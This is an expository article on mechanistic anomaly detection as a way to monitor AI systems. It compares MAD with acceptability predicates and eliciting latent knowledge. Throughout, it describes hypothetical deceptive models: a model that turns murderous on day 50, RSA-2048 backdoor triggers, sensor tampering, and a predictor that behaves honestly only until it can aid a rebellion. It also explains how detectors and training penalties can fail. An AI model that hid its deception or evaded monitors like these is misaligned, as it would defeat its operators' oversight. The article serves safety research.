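# Mechanistic anomaly detection as an alternative to specifying safe cognition

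## Safety checks that need a description of acceptable thinking

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed way to monitor an artificial intelligence (AI) system for dangerous behaviour. The monitor would raise a flag when the system reaches a familiar-looking output through an unfamiliar internal process. Paul Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. MAD responds to a difficulty with older plans for inspecting such systems, which required someone to describe in advance what safe thinking inside a machine looks like. The candidate descriptions have all had problems.

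The systems in question are neural networks, which turn an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a very long series of simple arithmetical steps. A network's weights are the numbers that stay the same from one input to the next, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Developers usually start with random weights, run the network on many examples, score the results with a loss function (lower is better), and use an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Afterwards they can read every weight and activation, but it is mostly unclear what reasoning those numbers represent.

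The training examples cover some range of cases in some proportions, which is called the training distribution. The system will encounter other cases in use, and good training scores are evidence only about cases like the ones the developers sampled. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave an example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Suppose a system checks the date each day, behaves well before day 50, and kills everyone once day 50 arrives. If training runs to day 40 and deployment to day 60, the system gets perfect training scores, but they give no evidence about what it will do on day 50. A change between the cases seen in training and those encountered later is called a distribution shift, and the new cases are called out of distribution.

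The same gap can open in real systems without anything as crude as a date check. In an earlier episode of the podcast, AXRP (2021), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger stressed the difference between the loss function used to train a model and the objective the trained model follows internally. The two can match throughout training and diverge later. Hubinger worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it will pursue later. If it misbehaved during training, gradient descent would change its weights and the goal would be lost.

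Backdoors produce a similar outward pattern. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testers cannot produce some triggers. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) takes from Christiano the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Nobody had factored it, so nobody could write the triggering input, but the model could recognise the factors with a single multiplication once someone published them. Researchers have since built misaligned models on purpose to study whether training can remove the misalignment. Hubinger discusses one such project, "Sleeper Agents", in AXRP episode *39* (2024).

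Would more testing help? Hubinger works out a favourable case, in which a model misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability at every step, and deployment is statistically identical to training. An observer who starts with no opinion about that probability (a uniform prior) and then sees *n* good steps should put the chance of at least one bad step in the next *m* at

*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1).

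After a million good steps, the risk of at least one bad step is about 1 per cent over a deployment of ten thousand steps and about 50 per cent over a deployment of another million. Widely used systems take far more steps in deployment than anyone can supervise in testing. These estimates also assume that testing and deployment present identical cases, which is the first assumption to fail when a model is looking for differences between them. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the core difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes", meaning that an AI system has to reject catastrophic options that nobody can safely offer it as a test.

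### Looking inside during training

If behaviour doesn't settle the question, an overseer might inspect the model's internals during training. Hubinger's 2019 essay describes one way to do this, based on Christiano's notion of acceptability, which has to satisfy two conditions. Developers must be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptable behaviour must not make a hard problem much harder. The standard is deliberately low, so a model can make an honest mistake or do nothing of interest and still be acceptable.

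Ordinary adversarial training sets an adversary to search for inputs on which the model misbehaves, then penalises the model for them. The RSA-2048 trigger defeats it, since the adversary cannot produce the input. Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary hand over a description instead, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, built from a strengthened version of the model itself and at first including humans, then estimates how likely such an input is in deployment and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if one arrives. For a model M and a description α, the penalty is the product of the two:

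penalty(M) = P(α(x)) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x | α(x)), with x drawn from deployment.

The overseer has no such x to run the model on, so the second factor has to come from understanding how the model works. Hubinger accepts that the scheme therefore has little chance without tools that make the model transparent to its overseer.

Around 2020 he developed the idea into a research agenda under the name acceptability verification, which he later left unfinished. At its centre is an acceptability predicate, a yes-or-no test of some condition on the model's reasoning. The condition is a positively specified safety property: it states what the reasoning must be like in order to count as safe. Write S(M) if model M is free of the catastrophic trait in question, A(M) if M really meets the chosen condition, and O(M) if the overseer believes that it does. Hubinger's two basic requirements, for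 every model M, are

A(M) → S(M)

S(M) and O(M) → A(M).

The first requirement is that meeting the condition rules out the catastrophic trait. The second is that the overseer's approval is reliable, but only for models that lack the trait, because a capable enough deceptive model might fool any overseer. Since the overseer's verdict on a deceptive model may be wrong, training must never produce one, even temporarily. The condition therefore needs a margin, so that a model becoming deceptive fails the test while it is still harmless, and gradient descent must push it back at that stage. A wider margin makes this safer but also rejects more models that are both safe and useful.

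The obvious candidate for the condition is "contains no deception", but the overseer would first have to define deception, and the everyday word covers too much. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Hubinger distinguishes it from mere dishonesty. A language model trained on many examples of people making the same programming error will reproduce the error, even if in some sense it knows the correct code. Under a broad definition that is a lie, and a test that forbade it would reject models for a fault that involves no scheming. The narrower definition is harder to apply, because the overseer must find something in the network that functions as a goal, something that functions as knowledge of the training process, and a dependence of the good behaviour on both. A network need not keep these in separate places or in a form that matches human words.

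Hubinger advised against testing for deception directly. A model that passes today may become deceptive after further training, and one that is already deceptive will try to evade the test. Worse, a penalty for detected deception can train the model to hide its deception better, which from the outside looks the same as removing it.

Hubinger's preferred condition was myopia, which he hoped would exclude deception without anyone having to look for it. A deceptively aligned model gives up something now to gain something later, so a model that doesn't care about later would seem to have no motive to deceive. But definitions of myopia differ. *Non-myopia stories* calls a model myopic if it cares only about what happens in the current training episode. In one account in Hubinger's agenda, a myopic model returns whatever it predicts that an idealised hierarchy of humans, each consulting others,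 would return. An overseer would check for the first property by looking for limits on the model's concern with the future, and for the second by looking for evidence of imitation.

The overseer cannot infer the answer from the training set-up either. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and only myopic cognition is a fact about how the model reasons. The essay also describes several ways that a time limit on what a model cares about fails to exclude deceptive alignment. In one of its examples, a myopic imitator sees a human buying paperclips, concludes that humans tend to acquire paperclips, and sets about converting the universe into them. "No deception" meets the first requirement above by definition but has trouble meeting the second, while it is unclear whether myopia meets the first.

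### The diamond in the vault

Goals and time horizons are hard to define, but the difficulty remains even for a fact as simple as whether a diamond is in a room. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

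In one of the sequences, the vault keeps a thief out and the diamond stays on its pedestal. In another, the thief leaves with the diamond while a tampered camera keeps showing it in place. The predictor is accurate, so it outputs the same pictures of a diamond on a pedestal in both cases. Any check that takes only those pictures as its input must give the same verdict for both. Reading the action sequences would help if people could follow them, but the plans that matter are too complicated, which is why the owner wanted an AI system.

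The natural response is to install more sensors, so that tampering with only some of them makes their readings disagree. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses such disagreements as training examples for a detector. Tampering with every sensor, however, can leave no disagreement to detect. In the interview with Filan, Xu describes an AI system that has killed everyone and hacked the cameras and heartbeat monitors, so that a lone survivor with access to every instrument on Earth could not tell that the others were dead. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but object to depending on them, because the owner would be adding instruments to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

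Yet the predictor has to take the tampering into account to forecast correctly what a tampered camera will show, so its activations should carry some trace of it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its observable predictions do not reveal it. The first thing to try is a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it still answers truthfully in hard ones.

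Two different reporters would get the same loss in this training. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space. A direct translator looks up which point holds the diamond and puts the result into words. A human simulator ignores those internal variables and uses the predicted footage to work out what a person watching it would believe. The two give identical answers on the simple cases, but on the tampered camera the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Mistakes in the human labels favor the simulator, because it reproduces them and gets a lower loss than the translator.

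Better training data only partly solves the problem. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and label the outcome from inside knowledge. A reporter that simulates a naive onlooker would then fail, but one that simulates the best reasoning a human could do from the footage would still pass. It would go wrong only on tricks that exploit physics no human understands, which humans cannot label.

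Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a general version of the point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the training environment as a causal diagram and call an answer honest if the model itself considers it the most probable. In their theorem, the evaluator never errs on the training cases but would err on some case outside them. If the training method has no preference among models that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator's errors do occur in training and follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator.

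The first result doesn't establish how likely a network is to learn direct translation. Direct translation may still be the more natural thing to learn, a hope that Christiano and colleagues found plausible at first sight. The theorem also covers only "indifferent" methods, which excludes any method that favours one model over another because of how each arrives at its answers. Using such a method seems to require examining the network's internals, where the overseer discussed earlier lacked a description of what to look for.

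Mechanistic anomaly detection examines a model's internals but doesn't need a description of acceptable thinking. The overseer collects a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. Whatever happens inside the predictor in those cases is treated as the normal reason the diamond appears. When a new case has the same reassuring footage, the overseer tries to determine whether the footage has its usual cause or a different one. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image usually stays constant because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, but here it stays constant because the robber engineered a match. An overseer who could compare those two causes as they appear in the predictor's computation would have grounds for alarm without having defined theft, tampering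 or deception.

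## Defining an anomaly by the mechanism that produced the output

The idea of comparing causes goes back to a strategy near the end of the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that favours the direct translator over the human simulator. People expect a reporter's answers to be related in certain ways. For example, if the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, it is very likely still there after 11. Both reporters give answers that fit this expectation, but for different reasons. The translator's answers fit because something inside the predictor represents objects as staying in place from one moment to the next. The simulator's answers fit because it searches for a plausible explanation of the footage, and an explanation in which the diamond repeatedly vanishes and reappears would be implausible.

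Christiano and colleagues proposed to examine these "reasons" for consistency. By a reason they meant, roughly, a way to verify that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest reason is "just because", which means running the whole computation on many inputs and checking that the answers are consistent. A better reason might be that one neuron (a single intermediate number in the network) represents the diamond at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a large weight connects them. Training could then look for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and prefer reporters whose reason lies in the predictor. The team was more excited about this approach than any of its others, but admitted that it could not yet say what reasons are or what to do with them.

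Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center moved almost entirely to an altered form of this approach. In Christiano's November 2022 post, the overseer looks for the reason behind a pattern in the predictor's own output instead of selecting a reporter. That reason must be mechanistic, Christiano's term for an explanation in terms of the weights and the input alone. Such an explanation should exist because, once training is over, the weights and the input determine what the network does. In one sense, a network also predicts that diamonds stay put because its developers trained it to match reality, but that explanation applies to every prediction the network makes and so can't distinguish one from another.

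### The formal statement

The general version concerns a function *f* that turns an input into a number. Christiano thinks of *f* as an AI model composed with some property of its output. The model might predict camera footage, for instance, and a further step might score whether the footage shows a safe diamond. The overseer has a trusted set *D*, on which *f* varies around its average value E[*f*]. A new input *x*\* then arrives, and the overseer asks how much of the deviation

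*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new ones.

For *f* to vary, the trusted set needs low scores as well as high ones, such as robberies in plain view alongside quiet nights. The reference to variation matters because anything that stays constant throughout *D* cannot explain differences within *D*, so if it changes on the new input, its effect counts as new. In the interview with Filan, Xu applies this to the model that turns murderous on day 50. Any explanation of why this model never kills anyone in training must include the fact that the date check always gives the same result. This is no longer true on day 50, so a monitor could raise a flag without knowing what the model does once the result changes.

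Christiano's example of deceptive alignment works in a similar way. A model trained to predict videos picks whatever outputs it expects will lead to the most paperclips. On *D* it always concludes that it must predict accurately to survive, so its outputs differ from case to case only because its beliefs about the videos differ. After deployment it starts giving false answers that will help a robot rebellion. It uses the same world model as before, so a monitor that only recorded which parts of the network were active might not detect the change. But the outputs now vary with the model's strategy, and Christiano hopes that this difference is detectable. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* leaves open whether sensor tampering always involves a distinct mechanism.

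The choice of *f* also affects what counts as an anomaly. Xu describes a chain of three networks in which a policy proposes an action, a predictor forecasts the camera footage, and a classifier detects whether the footage shows a diamond. If *f* covers the whole chain, a new kind of plan may count as a new mechanism. If *f* begins at the predictor, the plan is just another input, and the monitor checks only how that plan leads to a diamond on camera.

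Christiano does not give a formula for how much of the deviation is due to old reasons and how much to new ones. Such a formula would require an exact notion of explanation, and he wrote that the Alignment Research Center did not yet have an adequate one. For very simple functions, though, the division is easy to do by hand.

### A function with two mechanisms

Take a function that returns 1 if either of two conditions holds and 0 otherwise:

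*f*(*x*) = *A*(*x*) OR *B*(*x*).

Suppose that *A* holds on half of the trusted set and *B* on none of it. Then E[*f*] = 0.5, and *f* agrees with *A* on every trusted input, so variation in *A* explains all the variation in *f*. To find out what the usual reasons would produce on a new input, hold *B* at 0, where it always was on *D*, and let *A* take its new value. The result is simply *A*(*x*\*), which gives

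*f*(*x*\*) − 0.5 = [*A*(*x*\*) − 0.5] + [*f*(*x*\*) − *A*(*x*\*)].

The left-hand bracket is the part that comes from the usual reasons and the right-hand bracket is the part that does not.

| *A*(*x*\*) | *B*(*x*\*) | *f*(*x*\*) | Deviation | From the usual reasons | From new reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
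| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The deviation is the same whenever the output is 1, so an observer who sees only *f* cannot tell these cases apart. The new part is nonzero only when *B* alone produces the output, in which case the usual reasons would have led to the opposite answer.

The bottom row is less clear-cut. Both conditions hold, and *A* would have produced the output anyway, so this calculation raises no alarm even though *B* has fired for the first time. Someone worried about *B* might prefer a stricter rule that flags every input on which it fires. Asking how much of the deviation is normal isn't enough to choose between these rules.

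The example is also easy because *A* and *B* already appear by name in the formula. With a trained network, the overseer starts from the weights and has to discover that there are two routes to the output before asking which one the network used.

### Odd inputs, odd outputs and labelled examples

Industry has long used ordinary anomaly detection. In Xu's example, a factory takes several measurements of each widget and withholds any widget that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more of them. The manufacturer doesn't need to know what a bad widget is, only that the average one is good. MAD applies the same logic to how *f* handles an input, though the input itself may be normal.

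An unusual input and an unusual mechanism can each occur without the other. Xu considers a system that turns against people with a probability of one in a billion, even though all its inputs come from its training distribution. A filter for unusual inputs would miss this, because the input that triggers the behavior is as ordinary as the rest. Yet the system processes that input in a way that it never used on the trusted set. Conversely, a model that has learned to add might be given larger numbers than any it was given before. The input is unusual, but Xu would not want it flagged if the model adds the numbers by the same algorithm.

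Monitoring outputs fails for a different reason, which is that an anomalous mechanism can produce a correct output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a photo "airplane". It might do so because of the wings and the sky, or because an attacker has planted a small visual trigger that overrides everything else in the picture. If the photo does show an airplane, the label is correct either way, so checking its accuracy can't show which mechanism produced it.

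A reader of a 2024 post by the researcher Erik Jenner and his collaborators suggested a similar test for language models. A model is asked for 78 + 92, then asked again with an added string of text optimised to make it answer "170" to any sum. Both answers are the same and correct, but with the string added, the answer no longer depends on the numbers. Someone replying below the post agreed that this looks like a different reason for the answer, but pointed out a difficulty with using it as a test. When the forced answer happens to be correct, it is hard to know how far the anomalous mechanism is responsible, since the model may also have done the sum. This is the same situation as the bottom row of the table, except that here nobody can read off *A* and *B*.

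Developers might instead train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Given enough labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers, a probe may learn to tell them apart. But it needs examples of what it is supposed to catch, and in the function above *D* contains no input on which *B* fires. Training a probe to recognise *A* doesn't help either. *A* and *f* always agree on the trusted set, so a probe that has learned to detect *f* instead gets a perfect score there, but will wrongly detect *A* when *B* is the cause.

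Jenner and his collaborators define the problem as one without labels. A developer may have untrusted inputs but doesn't know which of them are anomalous. If the developer knew, the task would be ordinary supervised learning. The researchers add that real situations may be easier. For instance, if a system has tried to tamper with its sensors and failed, developers would certainly want to use the record of the attempt.

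### Cases that occur in ordinary language models

In the post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano lists behaviours that language models can already produce in more than one way. Each case consists of a behaviour *X*, a familiar mechanism *A* and a new mechanism *B*. The tester collects many instances in which *A* produces *X*, then checks whether a detector can distinguish further such instances from those in which *B* produces *X*.

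In one example, *X* is a character in a story answering a factual question incorrectly. The model may not know the answer (mechanism *A*), or it may know the answer but predict that the character wouldn't know or would lie (mechanism *B*). The trusted set might consist of stories with questions so obscure that the model itself gets them wrong (*A*), while the new input might be a story in which a small child names London as the capital of France (*B*). A tester could get some evidence about which mechanism produced a wrong answer by asking the model the same question outside the story.

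Another case is a natural version of the OR function. Someone asks the model whether at least one of two propositions is true, and it answers yes. In all the trusted instances it does so because it classifies the first proposition as true, and in the new instance because it classifies the second as true. This difference isn't alarming, but it is useful for testing because the model gives the same one-word answer every time, so a detector has to use something other than the answer.

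Christiano also describes a model that reports one event at 12:03pm and another at 12:04pm. Usually it does this because it represents the events as a minute apart. But it could also produce the same text because it represents the later event as scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the earlier one. These two reasons imply very different things about what happened.

In another of his cases, the alternative to the usual mechanism is just coincidence. A person in a text answers a question consistently when it comes up twice in different forms. Normally the model gives matching answers because it recognises that the question is the same, but they could also match by chance. A detector should notice when the usual explanation no longer applies, even if no other explanation replaces it. Christiano and colleagues had set a similar standard in 2021. They wrote that if someone had replaced a person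 with a double, it would be acceptable for the AI to attribute the resemblance to chance, as long as it didn't attribute it to their being the same person.

None of these distinctions is dangerous, and a detector that handled them all might still miss a deceptive model. One advantage is that they arise in models nobody has altered to produce them. Christiano thinks researchers would learn a lot by building tools that can easily make such distinctions, and that it would be easy to write a very long list of further cases.

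### Recognising an attack and searching for one

Planted backdoors are more artificial, but results are easy to score because the tester knows which inputs trigger the backdoor. In Christiano's version, someone trains *f* to perform a task on a clean set *D* and to output large numbers on a separate backdoor set. The backdoor has very little effect on clean inputs. A defender who has the model and the clean set then receives an input on which *f* is large, and must decide whether the backdoor caused the large output.

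Researchers can make backdoor detection harder by requiring the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor. If the defender could reliably win under that rule, Christiano would take it as meaningful evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model.

Christiano distinguishes this task from finding a backdoor in a model "at rest". In the Trojan Detection Challenge, participants receive a model that may contain a backdoor. They have to decide whether it does, or construct an input that activates it, without being shown an attack. He expects recognising an attack to be "radically easier".

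The RSA-2048 trigger from the previous section shows why. A defender can't construct it in advance, but when it appears in an input, it activates a branch of the computation that was inactive on every trusted input, and the defender only has to notice this. Jenner and his collaborators also think that judging a given input is easier than extracting a trigger from a model, and arguably sufficient.

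The easier task gives a later warning, however. A developer who finds a backdoor at rest can decline to release the model, while a monitor that recognises attacks has to run on every input and intervene before the output does harm. Christiano would respond to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. He accepts that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or nobody can supervise the flagged case well enough to retrain on it.

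### A version without a theory of explanation

Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, restates the proposal, focusing less on the Alignment Research Center's mathematical theory of explanation and more on how the proposal relates to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field try to explain, in terms people can understand, how a network computes its outputs. If they succeeded completely, they could tell from a model's computation whether it was about to act against its operators.

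Researchers may not always be able to get that far. Christiano and colleagues argued in 2021 that the hard cases are those where a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals. Researchers who look for "the diamond" in such a network have many candidate interpretations, some of which may reflect how they interpret the network more than how it works.

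Jenner's argument supposes that researchers only partly understand a vault predictor. They have studied it only on cases without tampering, and have drawn a diagram of the parts of the network that matter in those cases. They can explain each part's value from the values of the parts that feed into it. Other parts of the network never seemed to matter, and the researchers don't know what they do. When tampering occurs, one of these neglected parts affects the prediction, and some value in the diagram no longer follows from its inputs. The researchers can then raise an alarm without ever having understood tampering.

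This procedure doesn't use the researchers' understanding of the parts they did study. If they erased every label, including "diamond", the same value would still fail to follow from its inputs. The detector needs only the diagram, which a computer could find automatically and which might mean nothing to a human reader.

Christiano's question is what share of a deviation comes from the usual reasons. That share has no exact meaning until someone defines "reasons." Jenner and his collaborators restate the problem as a classification task in which a method is given *f*, a trusted distribution and an untrusted distribution, and must label each untrusted input as normal or anomalous. Any method that labels inputs well is acceptable, whether or not it contains an explanation. Researchers can therefore build test problems, compare methods and improve them step by step, as in most of machine learning.

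Defining an anomaly by its mechanism leaves researchers without an independent standard of correctness. Jenner and his collaborators acknowledge that no definition of an anomalous mechanism is generally accepted, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Until one is found, the labels in a test problem depend on the intuitions of whoever built it.

A looser standard also admits methods that are hard to distinguish from ordinary anomaly detection. Jenner mentions one that fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to a network's activations on trusted inputs, then flags any new input whose activations are too improbable. He regards such methods as useful baselines but arguably unprincipled, because they treat activations as a list of numbers and ignore how the network computes one from another. In Xu's addition example, larger numbers may well produce activations outside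 the trusted range, and the detector would then flag them even though the network is using the same algorithm.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a test that makes small changes to a network's weights and tracks how the loss on each input changes. Losses on inputs that rely on the same mechanism should change together, so the method flags a new input if its loss doesn't change in step with that of any trusted input. Suppose a network computes the OR function and uses separate weights for *A* and *B*. Changing the weights for *A* would shift the loss on trusted inputs where *A* fires and on new inputs where it fires, however strange the new ones look. The loss on an input where only *B* fires would hardly change. It would respond instead to changes in the weights for *B*, which made no difference on the trusted set.

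## What is gained, and what must still be specified

Mechanistic anomaly detection protects people only if several separate claims are true. As a numbered argument, the case for it runs as follows.

1. There is a trusted set of cases on which the behaviour occurs for good reasons.
2. Dangerous behaviour would come from a different mechanism.
3. It is possible to explain the usual mechanism.
4. A monitor can detect departures from that mechanism at an acceptable cost.
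5. The operators can do something useful with a flag.

Premise 1 requires a way to judge cases without the detector, since the detector learns what is normal from those cases. Premise 2 has to hold for every failure the overseer hopes to catch, including ones nobody has imagined. It would be false for a model that used the same calculation to serve people and later to betray them. Premise 3 requires a definition of explanation that an algorithm can apply and a practical way to find explanations for large networks. In the discussion below his Alignment Research Center post, Christiano wrote that if the approach failed, it would most likely fail here. The burden in premise 4 includes both the computing needed to tell mechanisms apart and the false alarms that harmless new mechanisms would set off. Premise 5 requires the flag to arrive while somebody can still prevent the harm.

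### What the overseer no longer has to define

With MAD, the overseer does not have to look for goals or knowledge of the training process in the model, as a test for deception would require. Suppose a model always decides to tell the truth on the trusted set. Christiano points out that replacing this decision with a fixed "tell the truth" would leave the model's behaviour on that set unchanged. If the model later decides to lie, the fixed value no longer explains its output. As with Xu's date check, the overseer can notice the change without knowing what it means. In the interview with Filan, Xu described checking for such a change as "maybe an easier thing to do, maybe not, who knows".

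Nobody has to understand the explanation either. Christiano is willing to assume that the network's picture of the world is as strange as possible, as long as it gives rise to the appearance of stable diamonds. But if people can't read the explanation, something else has to check it. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, worried that this would take a second AI, and that a third might then have to check whether the second was reasoning normally. Christiano replied that there isn't supposed to be a second AI. The detector searches for an explanation of the behaviour on the trusted set, then for a part of that explanation that covers nearly all of the behaviour but not the new output. He described both searches as problems in NP, meaning that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer even if finding one is hard. An explanation that passed the check would be acceptable whatever its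 source. Christiano's answer depends on premise 3, because nobody can program the check without a definition of explanation.

The same detector might also cover failures that otherwise need separate tests. Besides sensor tampering and deceptive alignment, Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that honestly forecasts what it will observe but suspects that it is in a simulation, and concludes that the simulation's creators built it to influence predictors like itself. Its forecasts are reasonable in ordinary conditions, but at key moments it expects the creators to use their influence by changing what it observes, and it changes its forecasts to match. This model should pass a test for deception, because it has no hidden goal and reports what it believes. Christiano expects MAD to flag it for the same reason as a deceptive model, because the belief that changes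 its forecasts had no such effect on the trusted set.

ARC's later overview of its work, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says that a working version of MAD would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the system's designers didn't intend). It adds that nobody has yet turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

The two approaches place different demands on the overseer.

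| | Acceptability predicate | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| What people state in advance | A condition that safe reasoning meets | A behaviour, and cases in which it is good |
| What the tools must establish | Whether the model meets the condition | Whether an output has its usual cause |
| When the check happens | Throughout training | On each new output |
| If the check is too strict | It rejects safe models | It flags safe outputs |
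| If the model is already deceptive | The overseer may wrongly approve it | The check can still work if the betrayal uses a new mechanism |

The last row matters most for safety. Hubinger's scheme has to prevent training from ever producing a deceptive model, while MAD could in principle let operators use one for as long as it behaves well. They would then depend on the monitor to catch the first time it misbehaves. An acceptability predicate, if it worked, would give them grounds to trust the model on every input, whereas MAD checks one output at a time.

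### What the overseer still has to choose

In Xu's proposal, the overseer picks certain behaviours to monitor, such as a classifier labelling the diamond as on camera, and the detector looks for new causes of those behaviours. The detector would miss any harm that doesn't affect them. For example, a system could guard the diamond in the usual way while emptying the owner's bank account, and the diamond would still appear on camera for the normal reason.

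The overseer also has to decide how much of the history behind the behaviour should be normal. The commenter Vaniver gave the example of a new cancer drug, which can't cure anyone "for the normal reason" because no such cure exists yet. Christiano answered that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but needn't remain healthy for the normal reason.

Another choice is the share of bad reasons to tolerate, which Christiano writes as ε. He allows bad reasons to account for some of the behaviour on the trusted set, as long as their share is less than ε. The detector may then drop from the full explanation any group of mechanisms whose combined share is at most ε, in case those are the bad ones. The remaining mechanisms form a sub-explanation, and if it doesn't account for a new output, the detector flags that output.

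Suppose that mechanisms *A*, *B* and *C* account for 70, 29.5 and 0.5 per cent of the trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe. If ε is 1 per cent, the detector may leave out *C*, so it flags any output that *C* alone produces. If ε is 0.1 per cent, the detector must include all three, so it treats *C* as normal. Only the larger ε catches *C* if it is tampering that slipped into the trusted set, but if *C* is a rare honest mechanism, the larger ε causes a false alarm whenever *C* alone produces the output. The percentages are the same in both situations, so the overseer has to choose ε from knowledge of how people collected the trusted set.

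Christiano gives an extreme case in which ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond in view. Each kind is rare enough to leave out, so the detector can't distinguish any of them from tampering and would flag ordinary cases. He considers such false alarms manageable, because the overseer could make ε smaller or ask the AI for plans that keep the diamond safe for roughly the usual mixture of reasons.

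These shares depend on how finely the overseer divides the mechanisms. If *B* is really sixty equally common variants, each contributes just under 0.5 per cent. With ε at 1 per cent, the detector could leave out any one of them, so it would flag ordinary cases of all sixty. A detector that could divide mechanisms without limit could always leave out whatever produced a given case, so it would flag everything. Christiano therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label individual cases as good or bad at will. Xu doubts that a network's mechanisms will form a neat list of terms, and expects "an entire layered mess of different mechanisms constantly interacting with each other".

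### Whether the specification has only moved

A critic could say that these choices still specify safe cognition, only indirectly. The overseer no longer writes "contains no deception", but the trusted set, ε and the division into mechanisms together determine which internal processes pass. An overseer who gets them wrong approves the wrong processes without ever seeing a description of them, whereas people can at least argue about a written condition.

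In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Ramana Kumar objected that the proposal might be true by definition. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of its reassuring footage still applies. But if the predictor "knows" something only when that fact is part of the explanation of its output, no counterexample is possible. Kumar suspected that the post had defined knowledge this way and then claimed to have solved the problem of eliciting it.

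Christiano disagreed and suggested three ways researchers could find out whether the claim is false. They could look for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms although no explanation separates them. They could also drop the word "knows" and look for a training process that produces an elaborate tampering plan which no explanation distinguishes from honest protection. Once a method exists, they could test it on backdoors, sensor tampering and the natural cases from language models. Christiano conceded that such investigations are difficult without a clear formal notion of explanation.

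The critic is right that the overseer still has to specify something, but most of the choices are easier. A guard can check whether a diamond is in a vault by opening the door, while nobody has a comparable way to check whether a network contains a goal. The behaviour, the trusted set and ε all concern events outside the network, and an overseer could keep the same choices if developers replaced the network with one of a different design. How finely to divide mechanisms, however, concerns the network's interior, and inspecting the vault cannot settle it. Unless a theory of explanation supplies the division, the overseer will have to judge the structure of the model's cognition, though not its honesty or goals.

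### Vetting the trusted set

Premise 1 is easiest to satisfy where people can check outcomes directly. If auditors thoroughly examine *n* randomly chosen cases and find nothing bad, they can be 95 per cent confident that the bad share is below about 3/*n*. About 300 clean audits would support an ε of 1 per cent, but an ε of one in a billion would require about three billion. The auditors also need tamper-proof evidence, so they would have to open the vault instead of watching the footage. For tricks that no human could detect even in person, the owner would have to restrict the set to situations where they are very unlikely, such as when people wrote the action sequences and understand what each step does.

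A set of cases that contains no tampering may still not be clean enough. If tampering could have occurred under the conditions in which people collected the cases, Christiano expects the best explanation of the behaviour to include it alongside the honest mechanisms. The overseer then has to choose an ε large enough to cover bad cases that could have occurred as well as any that did.

When the monitored system chooses its own actions, its good record may include cases where it only made things look good. Xu considers a system that always tries to make it look as though there is a diamond, and asks, "How do you know that your clean set is clean?" His tentative answer starts from a network with random weights, whose actions are too incoherent to hack every sensor. If the diamond appears on camera while that network is choosing the actions, it is really there. The overseer could then ask whether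 the diamond appears for the same reason under a more sophisticated policy. Xu said that he didn't quite know what was going on here. His procedure uses the detector to vet the detector's own trusted set, so premise 1 would depend on premises 3 and 4. A random network also achieves very little, so its cases are easy to certify but represent few of the situations a capable system will meet. More of the system's later behaviour will look new if the trusted set is narrow.

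For deceptive alignment, "good reasons" has to mean something weaker. Christiano's paperclip-maximising predictor gives accurate answers on every trusted case, but its motive is bad, because it is accurate only to help itself survive. Premise 1 can therefore require only that the model did no harm on the trusted set, and the model's decision to be honest for the time being becomes part of the normal mechanism. Auditors can check this weaker requirement by looking at outcomes, but they learn nothing about the motive.

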